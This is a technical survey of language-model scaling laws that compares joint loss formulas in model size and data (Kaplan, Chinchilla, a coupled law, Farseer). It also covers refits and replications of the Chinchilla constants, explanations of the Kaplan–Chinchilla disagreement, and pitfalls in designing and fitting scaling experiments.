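A grid contains information that separate sweeps over N and D do not. With two model sizes and two amounts of text, there are four possible runs, and the two sweeps cover only three of them. The fourth, which trains the larger model on more text, shows whether the larger model gains more from the extra text than the smaller one does.

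### Three joint laws

Kaplan and colleagues proposed a formula for both quantities in 2020:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

N is the number of parameters excluding embeddings, and D is the number of unique tokens. Kaplan and colleagues wanted a formula that reduced to their law for model size alone when D became very large, and to their law for data alone when N did. They also wanted new values of N_c and D_c to be able to absorb a change of tokenizer, which should multiply the loss by a constant factor. Their third requirement, which they called speculative, was that at large D the gap between the loss and its limit should shrink in proportion to 1/D, as sampling noise would suggest. The fitted values were α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. The formula fitted well except on the smallest dataset, which had about 20 million tokens.

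The most widely used joint law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind study that researchers usually call Chinchilla after its largest new model:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

This is an additive law, with one term that depends only on N and another that depends only on D. Rosenfeld's 2019 formula contained the same kind of sum.

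Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, added one parameter, an outer exponent k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This is the additive law when k = 1, and the 2020 law when E = 0, β = 1 and k = α_D. Kaplan and colleagues had mentioned a very similar formula, without the constant E, in a footnote, but did not use it because it needed an extra parameter and did not satisfy their 1/D requirement.

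The additive and coupled laws can predict the same losses at the edges of a grid but different losses inside it. Suppose that a model would reach 2.5 nats with unlimited text, and that an unlimited model would reach 2.5 nats with a certain amount of text. The last column of the table shows the loss each law predicts when the first model trains on that amount of text. The predictions use published fits, with E = 1.69 for the additive law and E = 1.14 and k = 0.31 for the coupled law.

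| Law | Limit as D grows | Limit as N grows | Limit as both grow | Loss in the example, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | (N_c/N)^(α_N) | (D_c/D)^(α_D) | 0 | 2.69 |
| Additive | E + A/N^α | E + B/D^β | E | 3.31 |
| Coupled | E + (A/N^α)^k | E + (B/D^β)^k | E | 2.83 |

In the additive law, having too few parameters raises the loss by the same amount however much text the model is trained on. In the other laws, it raises the loss less when text is also short. Under the fitted 2020 law, going from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.17 nats for a model with 100 million parameters and by 0.37 nats for one with 1 billion. Under Hoffmann's fit, the same increase lowers the loss by 0.59 nats for a model of any size.

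### DeepMind's runs and the additive fit

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. N includes the embedding parameters, and D is the number of tokens seen in training. In one set of runs, they trained each model size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. In another, they fixed the compute at nine levels from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations and varied the model size at each level. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million.

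The joint fit used only the loss at the end of each run, and the learning-rate schedule matched the run's length. Partway through a long run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a shorter run with its own schedule. Fitting to these intermediate losses would make small amounts of text look less useful than they are. The final loss was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

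To find the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues minimized the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. They used the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion, so that outliers have less influence. The search started from a grid of 4,500 combinations of initial values, and they kept the best result:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

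Hoffmann and colleagues set the threshold for a large error at only about 0.1% of the loss. Runs below about 10^21 operations fitted less well, so the procedure treated many of them as outliers and the larger runs largely determined the fit. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict still larger runs, but it also suggests that the formula does not describe the whole grid equally well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication by Besiroglu and colleagues, arrived at different constants, so their values are not settled.

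In Hoffmann and colleagues' interpretation, E is the entropy of the text, and A/N^α is how far the best possible transformer with N parameters falls short of an ideal predictor. B/D^β is the further shortfall from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. This last term could in principle also depend on N, but they assumed that it did not, because theory suggests that the convergence rate of this kind of training is independent of the number of parameters. Their paper does not test the resulting additive form against one that couples N and D.

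The formula is easy to apply to DeepMind's Chinchilla and Gopher models, which used similar amounts of compute, about 5.9 × 10^23 and 5.0 × 10^23 operations.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | 406.4/N^0.34 | 410.7/D^0.28 | Predicted loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |

Gopher's larger size lowers its predicted loss by 0.03 nats relative to Chinchilla's, but its smaller training set raises it by 0.09. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection of varied text. This supports the predicted order of the two models but not the size of the gap. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla was more likely to have been trained on some of the test passages, because its training set was over four times as large.

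### The loss along the compute frontier

The exponents for N and D also determine how fast the loss falls with compute when the split between them is the best one. With C = 6ND fixed, making the model 1% larger means using 1% less text. The model term then shrinks by α percent of its value, and the data term grows by β percent of its value. At the lowest loss the two changes cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

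The terms therefore keep a constant ratio along the frontier and shrink at the same rate. Together with ND = C/6, this condition makes N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either one back into its term gives:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With Hoffmann's values the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.15. Using ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute.

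OpenAI's exponent for compute was only 0.050, but it applied to the total loss. At 10^20 operations, Hoffmann's fit predicts a compute-optimal loss of 2.60 nats, of which 0.91 is reducible. The total loss falls locally as C^(−0.054), close to OpenAI's rate. At 10^24 operations, only 0.22 nats are reducible, and the local exponent is 0.018. The two studies thus give similar slopes in the range both covered but disagree about larger runs, mainly because only Hoffmann's law includes an irreducible loss.

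### Testing whether model size and data interact

If the loss is the sum of a function of N and a function of D, the benefit of extra text does not depend on model size, so the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is zero everywhere. This is true for any two functions, so testing whether the mixed derivative is zero does not require knowing the exponents or even assuming power laws.

Such a test needs a dense grid with little noise. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, built one at the Chinese company StepFun as part of a project with about 1,000 training runs and 3 million GPU-hours. They called both the project and the resulting law Farseer. The main fit used 21 model sizes from 201 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Training data ranged from 1 billion to 512 billion tokens, with each amount about 1.4 times the one before. They kept the proportions of the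 network nearly constant and measured the loss in bits per character on a separate collection of web pages, books and academic papers.

They first looked at the drop in loss between runs of the same model size whose data differed by a factor of √2, L(N, D) − L(N, √2 × D). Subtracting removes the constant and any other term that depends only on N. For each model size, the drop closely followed a power law in D. Under an additive law, this power law would be the same for every model size, but in the StepFun runs both its exponent and its coefficient changed with N.

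The Farseer law allows for this with nine parameters:

L(N, D) = exp(a₃N^γ + b₃) + exp(a₂N^β + b₂) × D^(−exp(a₁N^α + b₁))

For a fixed N, this formula is a constant plus a power law in D, but the constant, the coefficient and the exponent all vary with N. With the published values, the exponent for data falls from about 0.42 for the smallest model in the fit to 0.21 for the largest. Despite its smaller exponent, the largest model gains more from extra text, because the smallest soon gets close to its limit. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.06 bits per character for the largest model and 0.04 for the smallest.

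The Farseer law's predictions make no sense far outside the grid. As N grows without limit, the predicted loss approaches 0.002 bits per character, however little text the model has seen. This would mean that a very large model trained on a single page could predict all other text almost perfectly. The law is a flexible fit to the measured losses, and it cannot be used to estimate the irreducible loss.

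Videau and colleagues estimated the mixed derivative directly from 404 of the StepFun runs. They fitted a curved surface to each run's nearest neighbors, giving closer ones more weight, and took the derivatives from that surface. The mixed derivative was non-zero across the whole grid and mostly negative. A negative value means that adding parameters reduces loss more when there is more training data, and that adding data reduces loss more when the model is larger.

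The evidence is persuasive because the estimates of the derivative mostly have the same sign and shrink smoothly in size as N and D grow. Non-zero estimates alone would be weak evidence, since measurement noise also produces them. The interaction is modest, with ten times as much text increasing the benefit of a small increase in model size by about 35%. Both analyses use the same StepFun runs, so their agreement is not a replication.

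#### Why an outer exponent

The simplest repair to an additive law is to add a term G/(N^μ D^ν), but the law can then predict that a larger model performs worse. G must be negative to make the mixed derivative negative, so the new term rises toward zero as N grows. For a large model trained on little text, that rise can outweigh the improvement from the main term.

The outer exponent k avoids this. When k is between 0 and 1, the mixed derivative is negative everywhere, and the loss always falls as N or D grows. On the StepFun grid and Meta's own grid, the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45, far below 1, the value at which the terms simply add.

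#### The case for keeping the additive law

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, treat the interaction between model size and data as a small correction that matters less for large, well-trained models. In their theory, the model-size and data terms have separate causes, and each has an exponent of one third. The exponent along the compute frontier is then one sixth, or 0.167, compared with 0.154 from Hoffmann's fit. They report that an additive law with these fixed exponents fits both the Chinchilla and StepFun runs well.

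Liu and Gore's check is less demanding than a test on held-out runs. They subtract the other fitted terms from the loss and see whether the remainder follows the expected line. For the Chinchilla data, they also leave out runs with very little text, which are among the runs where an interaction is easiest to see. Meta's estimates give another reason to doubt the additive law. When N and D grow by the same factor, the interaction shrinks at about the same rate as their separate effects, whereas a minor correction should shrink faster. But these rates come from models with at most 6.4 billion parameters, and the additive law may still become accurate at larger scales.

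### How well the laws extrapolate

A law with more free parameters will usually fit the same runs better, so predicting larger runs is a fairer test. Li and colleagues fitted the Farseer and additive laws to small runs and predicted others outside the grid, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, about four times the largest in the fit. The average error was 0.50% for the Farseer law and 2.68% for the additive law. Leaving the embeddings out of the parameter count N reduced the error for the 25.1-billion-parameter model by more than a factor of four.

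Videau and colleagues compared all three laws on the StepFun runs and on SK-Grid, Meta's set of about 130 runs. Its models had 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and trained on 316 million to 316 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For each grid, the team held back the largest models, the longest runs and a few runs beyond the grid in both directions. The table gives the average error in percent.

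| Law | StepFun, larger N | StepFun, larger D | StepFun, both larger | SK-Grid, larger N | SK-Grid, larger D | SK-Grid, both larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.46 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 |
| Farseer | 2.37 | 4.13 | 2.43 | 0.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Coupled | 0.47 | 0.88 | 2.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The additive law's 5.17% error on runs of about 10^22 operations is nearly as large as the improvement from ten times the compute. Under Hoffmann's fit, increasing compute from 10^22 to 10^23 operations lowers the loss by about 6%.

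The coupled law did best in every column, but its largest improvement, from 5.17% to 0.70%, rests on only three runs. It barely beat the additive law on the seven StepFun runs that were larger in both model size and data.

A different fitting method reversed that last result. Videau and colleagues fitted the additive law to differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels the loss floor E, and estimated E afterward. The additive law's error on the seven runs fell from 2.46% to 0.79%, lower than the coupled law's error with either method. Much of the additive law's error on those runs therefore came from a poor estimate of E. On the three large SK-Grid runs, the same method reduced the additive law's error only to 3.67%, so a poor estimate of E cannot explain all of the law's error.

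The coupled law's clearest success came when the researchers fitted only the low-compute edges of each grid, meaning small models trained on any amount of text and models of any size trained on little text. As in the rectangle test, but on a larger scale, the law had to predict the far corner from the other three. On runs beyond the grid in both model size and amount of text, the coupled law's error was 1.5% for StepFun and 1.2% for SK-Grid, compared with 9.8% and 14.6% for the additive law.

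#### Data with a weaker interaction

On Hoffmann's original runs, the fitted k was about 0.77 and the coupled law had little advantage. It lowered the error for longer runs from 0.63% to 0.51% but raised the error for larger models from 1.16% to 1.28%. On a second StepFun grid, with losses for code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, but the coupled law still lowered the error for longer runs from 0.60% to 0.26% when fitted to the full grid.

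Videau and colleagues suggest that training settings explain part of the difference between datasets. If a learning rate suits some parts of a grid better than others, the resulting differences in measured loss can create or hide an interaction. The value of k is therefore not yet established for transformers or for language models in general.

#### Conflicting results for the Farseer law

The Farseer law had an average error of 0.50% in StepFun's own test but 2.43% in a test by Videau and colleagues at Meta, on much the same large runs. Two differences between the tests favor StepFun's result. Videau and colleagues held back the largest models and longest runs in the grid, which left less data for fitting the law. They also fitted all nine parameters at once. StepFun had found that this gave errors about ten times those of its own method, even with over 30,000 starting points. StepFun's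 method fits each model size separately and then joins the results. It needs evenly spaced runs, and Videau and colleagues report that it did not give significantly better predictions in their setup.

The coupled law seems a better choice than Farseer for most purposes, since it has six parameters instead of nine and is easier to fit. In another test on the StepFun runs, Videau and colleagues grouped the runs by tokens per parameter and predicted the loss of each group's highest-compute runs from the rest. The average error was 0.60% for the coupled law, 0.80% for Farseer and 2.34% for the additive law.

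#### Effects on the floor and the frontier

The choice of law also changes the estimated loss floor, E, and the frontier exponent. On SK-Grid, the additive law gives E = 1.75 and a frontier exponent of 0.16, while the coupled law gives E = 1.14 and a frontier exponent, kαβ/(α+β), of 0.10. As with the 2020 results, a lower floor goes with a smaller exponent. On the StepFun grid, the coupled law's E is almost zero, but Videau and colleagues do not interpret this as evidence that text has no entropy. An exponent for the reducible loss therefore means little without its formula and floor.

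### Unique tokens and tokens seen

D stands for different quantities in Kaplan's joint law and Hoffmann's. Kaplan and colleagues counted each token once, however many times a model trained on it before early stopping. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to reduce memorization.

Hoffmann and colleagues mostly trained on their text only once, so D was both the number of unique tokens and the length of training. They could therefore use the training loss in place of the test loss, and combine their law with C = 6ND to find the frontier. Putting Kaplan's D into that formula would leave out the compute used in every pass after the first. The exponents 0.103 and 0.28 would thus not be directly comparable even if both laws had the same form.

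Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, studied the range between these two cases. They trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. In their law, U unique tokens repeated R times after the first pass are equivalent to U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)) fresh tokens, with R* about 15. Four passes over a text are then equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and further passes can never raise that multiple above 16. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion tokens once. The formula fails when repetition does harm, as in runs with 44 passes where the loss began to rise during training.

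Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that such harm was common when models had little unique text for their size. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. No formula that gives repeated tokens a value of zero or more can produce that result. They instead measured the extra loss compared with the same amount of fresh text, in bits per byte, and found that it was close to:

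0.0203 × [(R − 1) × N/U]^1.07

Here R is the total number of passes, and N includes the embeddings. With four passes, repetition adds about 0.003 bits per byte to the loss at 20 unique tokens per parameter and about 0.03 at 2. This increase depends on the ratio of N to U, so a sum of separate terms for model size and unique data cannot describe the loss once text repeats. Chai and Xiong fitted this formula to models with at most 361 million parameters, not counting embeddings, so its accuracy for much larger models is uncertain.

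## Replications and reanalyses of the published fits

Hoffmann's joint law and Kaplan's split between model size and data both depend on constants estimated by curve fitting. Other researchers have since refitted the same runs, repeated the experiments and tested which details change the results. Predictions within the range of the original runs were mostly accurate, but several of the constants were not.

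### How researchers fit the constants

Most studies fit the additive law, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, in the way Hoffmann and colleagues did. For each run they take the residual r, the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured loss. A residual of 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1% too high. They then look for the constants that minimize the total Huber loss:

Huber(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise

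With δ = 0.001, a run that misses by 2% counts about twice as much as one that misses by 1%. Under squared error it would count four times as much.

The search usually uses L-BFGS, which starts from a given point and reduces the fitting error step by step, using the slope and an estimate of the curvature. The error has several local minima, so the result depends on the starting point. Hoffmann et al. used 4,500 starting points, combining five values each for α, β and ln E with six each for ln A and ln B. Keeping the best of the results does not show how far it is from the best possible fit.

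Researchers usually compute confidence intervals for the fitted constants with the bootstrap. If the dataset has 240 runs, they draw 240 from it at random with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. They refit the law to this sample, repeat the process thousands of times and measure how much the constants vary. This shows how much the fit depends on which runs happened to be in the dataset, but it cannot reveal a wrong formula or a flaw that all the runs share.

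### A refit of the Chinchilla data

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered the data for 245 of Hoffmann's training runs from a figure. Each point's position gave the model size and compute, and its color gave the loss. The color scale had only 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01 nats. For the main fit, they dropped five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were unusually high.

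| Constant | Hoffmann's fit | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent of the best model size, β/(α+β) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The large changes in E, B and β nearly cancel in the middle of the data. At 100 billion tokens, E plus the data term is 2.00 nats with the original constants and 2.01 with the new ones. The two fits' predictions differ more outside that range. The refit halves the predicted gap between the losses of Chinchilla and Gopher, from about 0.06 to 0.03 nats.

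Rounding caused part of the poor fit. Hoffmann's paper printed β as 0.28, while comments in its source file gave 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data term about 13% too large. But even the unrounded original constants fit the recovered runs significantly worse than the refitted constants.

The narrow confidence intervals were the clearest sign of a problem with Hoffmann and colleagues' fit. They reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80% interval about 50 times wider, and calculated that the reported precision would require about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues had between 400 and 500.

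A lead author of Hoffmann et al. later confirmed that the optimizer had stopped too early because the DeepMind team averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it, which made each improvement hundreds of times smaller. The same error affected every bootstrap refit, so the constants barely moved from their starting values, and their small spread made the estimates appear more precise than they were.

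The correction strengthened the study's main advice. At Chinchilla's compute, the original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with the study's two other methods of analysis. The refit also gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the advice holds under other changes to the original analysis.

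### Why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed about model size

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found about C^0.5. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the best model would be 29 times larger under the first exponent and 10 times larger under the second. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues had not matched to the length of each run.

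#### Repeating the experiment step by step

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with over 900 training runs, covering 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. They began with a close copy of OpenAI's setup and corrected one feature after another. The table gives, for each stage, the exponent with which the best model size grows with compute.

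| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of OpenAI's setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimizer settings tuned, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan's exponent was 0.88 before the adjustment for batch size.

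OpenAI left the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, out of its compute figures. In the replication, that layer accounted for about 10% of the compute for the larger models but about 90% for the smallest. Counting it lowered the exponent by 0.13 to 0.17, the largest change of any step.

OpenAI warmed up every model for 1.57 billion tokens, raising the learning rate from zero. At low compute, the best run for a small model would have ended before the warmup did, so small models needed extra text to get past it. This made the best model size look too small at low compute, and its growth with compute look too steep. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters, which lowered the exponent for that growth by another 0.1.

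Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed matching the learning-rate decay to each run, but this correction lowered the exponent by only 0.03. The exponent was still about 0.5 in the final setup, where the learning rate stayed constant after warmup. Decay lowers the loss, so it matters for training a good model even though it hardly affects the split between model size and data.

The final correction was to tune the batch size, the learning rate and β₂, which controls how long past gradients influence the optimizer. With OpenAI's batch of half a million tokens, the best runs for small models lasted only a few hundred steps. Porian's team tuned all three settings on small models and extended the trends to larger ones. At Chinchilla's compute, the resulting law predicts a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

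The size of each drop could depend on the order of the corrections, but one extra experiment suggests that the order matters little for tuning. With tuned settings but OpenAI's warmup and compute count, the exponent on RefinedWeb was 0.717, 0.12 below the untuned copy. Tuning after the other corrections lowered it by 0.105. The 0.717 result is also close to Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73, so the batch-size adjustment did roughly what OpenAI intended.

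Porian's team tuned the settings for runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could favor that ratio. They estimate that the effect is small, and the exponent also stayed close to 0.5 on OpenWebText2, where they did no tuning. Their runs were much smaller than DeepMind's, but the two studies' methods differ most at that smaller scale.

The loss curves from the first and last setups nearly coincide. Long warmup and large batches raised the loss of small runs, while leaving a layer out of the compute count made those runs appear to use less compute. The two errors almost cancel, which helps explain why Kaplan's law relating loss to compute looked reasonable even though the recommended split of compute between model size and data was wrong.

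#### Deriving the disagreement from the parameter count

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, took a mathematical route. If a network keeps the same ratio of width to depth, the parameters in its layers grow as the cube of the width, while the embedding parameters grow in proportion to the width. The total is therefore

N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. A fit to DeepMind's model sizes gives ω ≈ 47,500. Embeddings then make up half the parameters when N is about 10 million.

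Pearce and Song put this formula into the additive law and worked out the best N for each amount of compute, excluding embeddings from both quantities. The resulting relationship is not a power law. With the refitted constants, its local exponent is about 0.76 for extremely small models, rises to about 0.85 at 10 million parameters and falls toward 0.51 for large models. They then simulated 20 models covering Kaplan's range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted a straight line on log-log axes. The exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with Hoffmann's original ones. A law with an exponent near 0.5 in total parameters can therefore produce roughly Kaplan's 0.73 when embeddings are excluded and the models are small.

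They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The same approach explains Kaplan's low exponent for loss against compute. Under the refitted law, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.178). When Pearce and Song simulated OpenAI's model sizes, left out the embeddings and fitted a law with no constant for irreducible loss, they got an exponent of 0.069, compared with Kaplan's unadjusted value of 0.057.

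#### Where the two explanations overlap

Both studies identify OpenAI's omission of the embeddings as the largest cause. OpenAI's models used the same table to read tokens in and to produce the output probabilities, so leaving out the embeddings also left out the last layer's compute. Both studies also found that the learning rate needs tuning for each model size and that learning rate decay has little effect on the split.

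They disagree about how much the omission explains. Pearce and Song attribute nearly the whole gap between 0.5 and 0.73 to it. Porian's team attributes less than half of a larger gap, between 0.5 and the unadjusted 0.88, to the omission and the rest to warmup and tuning. The range of model sizes probably explains some of this difference. Pearce and Song's simulation included models with under a thousand parameters, where embeddings dominate, while the smallest model in Porian's experiments had 5 million. The simulation also started from DeepMind's well-tuned runs, so it could not reveal a problem with OpenAI's warmup.

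### Runs at a fixed number of tokens per parameter

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) showed that training all the small models at the same number of tokens per parameter is a poor way to estimate a joint loss law. Many developers do this, often with 20 tokens per parameter, and it is a sensible way to get a good model from a fixed amount of compute.

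Suppose that every run has D = kN. Substituting this into the additive law gives

L = E + AN^(−α) + Bk^(−β)N^(−β)

If α and β are equal, the last two terms merge:

L = E + (A + Bk^(−α))N^(−α)

The runs now determine only the sum A + Bk^(−α), so a decrease in B can offset any increase in A without changing the fit.

In an invented example, k = 20 and α = β = 0.367, so k^(−α) is one third. One fit has A = 400 and B = 2,100, and another has A = 1,000 and B = 300. In both, A + Bk^(−α) is 1,100, so they predict the same reducible loss for every model trained at 20 tokens per parameter, and runs at that ratio cannot show which fit is right. For a model with a billion parameters, that loss is 0.55 nats. At 200 tokens per parameter, the first fit predicts 0.35 nats for the same model and the second predicts 0.52.

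The exponents α and β are rarely identical, but they are often close. Kricheli and colleagues used the condition number to measure how hard this makes it to estimate A and B separately. The condition number compares the variance of the least certain combination of A and B with that of the most certain one. For runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters, it grows as 1/(α − β)². Hoffmann's rounded exponents differ by 0.06 and those in the refit by 0.018, so this factor is about 11 times larger for the refit. Varying the tokens per parameter removes the problem, but changing the number of model sizes doesn't.

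#### Experiments with small models

Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 million to 77 million parameters on five collections of text. One set of runs used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined 10 model sizes with 12 amounts of text, from about 10 million to 276 million tokens. They fitted four joint laws to each set and used the fits to predict the same held-out runs.

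The grid gave better predictions in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, with a typical error of 0.156 nats, compared with 0.237 for the fixed ratios. The fixed ratios fitted their own training runs more closely, so a closer fit did not mean better predictions. The 1,500 comparisons are not independent, since they come from 50 combinations of text, law and number of passes, each fitted with 30 random seeds. The grid still had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations.

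This experiment supports the theory less strongly than the win rate suggests. The proof that a grid predicts better covers runs at a single ratio, but the comparison used runs at twelve ratios. When the team compared smaller subsets with equal numbers of runs, the grid won 68.5% of the time for the additive law and about half the time on the two specialized collections. On ten public releases of other researchers' losses, it won 50% of the time. The algebra shows that the constants are poorly determined, but it is unclear how often this makes predictions for large models inaccurate.

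Fits with better coverage could still produce implausible constants. For one collection, the fit to the fixed ratios gave a best model size that grows with compute as C^0.36, while the fit to the grid gave C^0.68 and an irreducible loss of zero.

#### An audit of published designs

Kricheli and colleagues also derived a test that needs only the planned ratios and a rough value for the data exponent. Among 206 candidate papers, they found 24 that fitted a joint law to runs whose ratios they could recover. With a limit of 100 on the condition number, 11 designs passed and 13 failed, 3 of which used a single ratio.

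Hoffmann's runs passed the test easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. The small runs used to plan the open OLMo models failed, with ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200. Most of the failures missed the limit by less than a factor of four, so their split between A and B is uncertain but their predictions may still be usable. The test is also approximate, and it rejects a design with ratios of 20 and 100 even though the exact condition number for ten model sizes is 80. The proposed remedy needs few runs, since a design with 20 runs divided evenly between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter passes.

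#### Different constants that fit equally well

Very different constants can fit the same runs, even when the ratios vary. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the additive law to four published sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, using 3,125 starting points. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well and extrapolated each law to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these laws by a factor of 14 in one dataset and 146 in another.

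Some of this uncertainty comes from poor optimization. Mlodozeniec and Frei used a method that can prove how close a fit is to the best one, and found that the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But in a simulated dataset, two laws with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum still gave estimates of the required compute that differed by a factor of 75.

These factors correspond to small differences in loss. Under Hoffmann's fit, the total loss near 10^24 operations falls with compute as C^(−0.018), so a 14-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 5%. A small error in a loss forecast can therefore mean a large error in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

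### Surveys of published fits

Researchers found the problems with Hoffmann's fit because they could recover the data from the paper's figure. In the survey *(Mis)Fitting*, Li and colleagues found that only 28 of 51 papers described their curve-fitting method, 19 provided analysis code and 17 provided losses or saved models. Most of those that gave the number of data points used fewer than 50, and only 13 included training runs for any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

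They then refitted joint laws to the recovered Chinchilla runs, Porian's runs and runs of their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters, changing one choice at a time.

The choice of learning rate had one of the largest effects. Using one rate for all model sizes gave very different laws from choosing the best rate for each. The range of runs also mattered. The recommended ratio for large models was below 18 tokens per parameter when the fit included only runs with at most 18, and above 22 when it included only runs with at least 22. Training only near an already popular ratio is therefore risky, because the fit partly reproduces the assumption behind the experiment.

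Excluding embedding parameters from N substantially changed the law fitted to Porian's runs, in line with Pearce and Song's analysis. Approximating compute as 6ND instead of counting it exactly had no visible effect. Replacing the Huber loss with another error measure mattered less than most other choices, though the recommended amounts of data still varied widely.

The starting point of the search could decide the fit even with the same data. On the recovered Chinchilla runs, a search that began at Hoffmann's published constants ended close to them, although the full grid of starting points found a better fit. Li and colleagues tried to fit Kaplan's joint formula, but their fits consistently put the optimal amount of training data at a single token. They suggest that details missing from Kaplan's 2020 paper may partly explain this.

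Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected losses from 485 existing models in more than 40 families, each made up of models with the same architecture and training data but different sizes. They fitted over 1,000 additive laws, each time using the smaller models in a family to predict the losses of the largest.

The best prediction errors were typically about 4%. Choshen's team consider this close to the practical limit, because training the same model from different random starting values can change the loss by up to 3.5%. They also found no widely adopted change in model design that had been justified by an improvement of less than 4%. But a 4% error in absolute loss is large compared with the roughly 6% reduction that a large run gets from ten times the compute. The controlled grids from StepFun and Meta gave much smaller errors, which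 suggests that inconsistent training accounts for part of the 4%.

All five constants differed greatly between model families, but Choshen and colleagues could often borrow A and α from another family and estimate the rest from one model. For the OLMo family, this method predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from a 1-billion-parameter one to within 1%. For Meta's OPT family, the prediction for 175 billion parameters was off by 37% when based on a model with 8.7 billion, and by 15% when based on one with 30 billion. As in the refit of the Chinchilla data, different constants can give similar predictions when the extrapolation is short.

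Choshen's team improved their predictions by including losses from partway through training, as long as they discarded roughly the first 10% of each run. Li and colleagues found that including these losses only sometimes made fits more stable. Hoffmann and colleagues had avoided them because the learning rate is still high at that point. Intermediate losses seem most useful when there are few finished runs, because the reduction in noise can then outweigh the bias.

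### Alternatives to a power law

All these refits take the form of the law for granted. Caballero and colleagues proposed a more flexible one in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which joins several power laws with smooth bends. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of robotics models, applies the version with one bend, or break:

L(C) = E + AC^(−α) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−βf)

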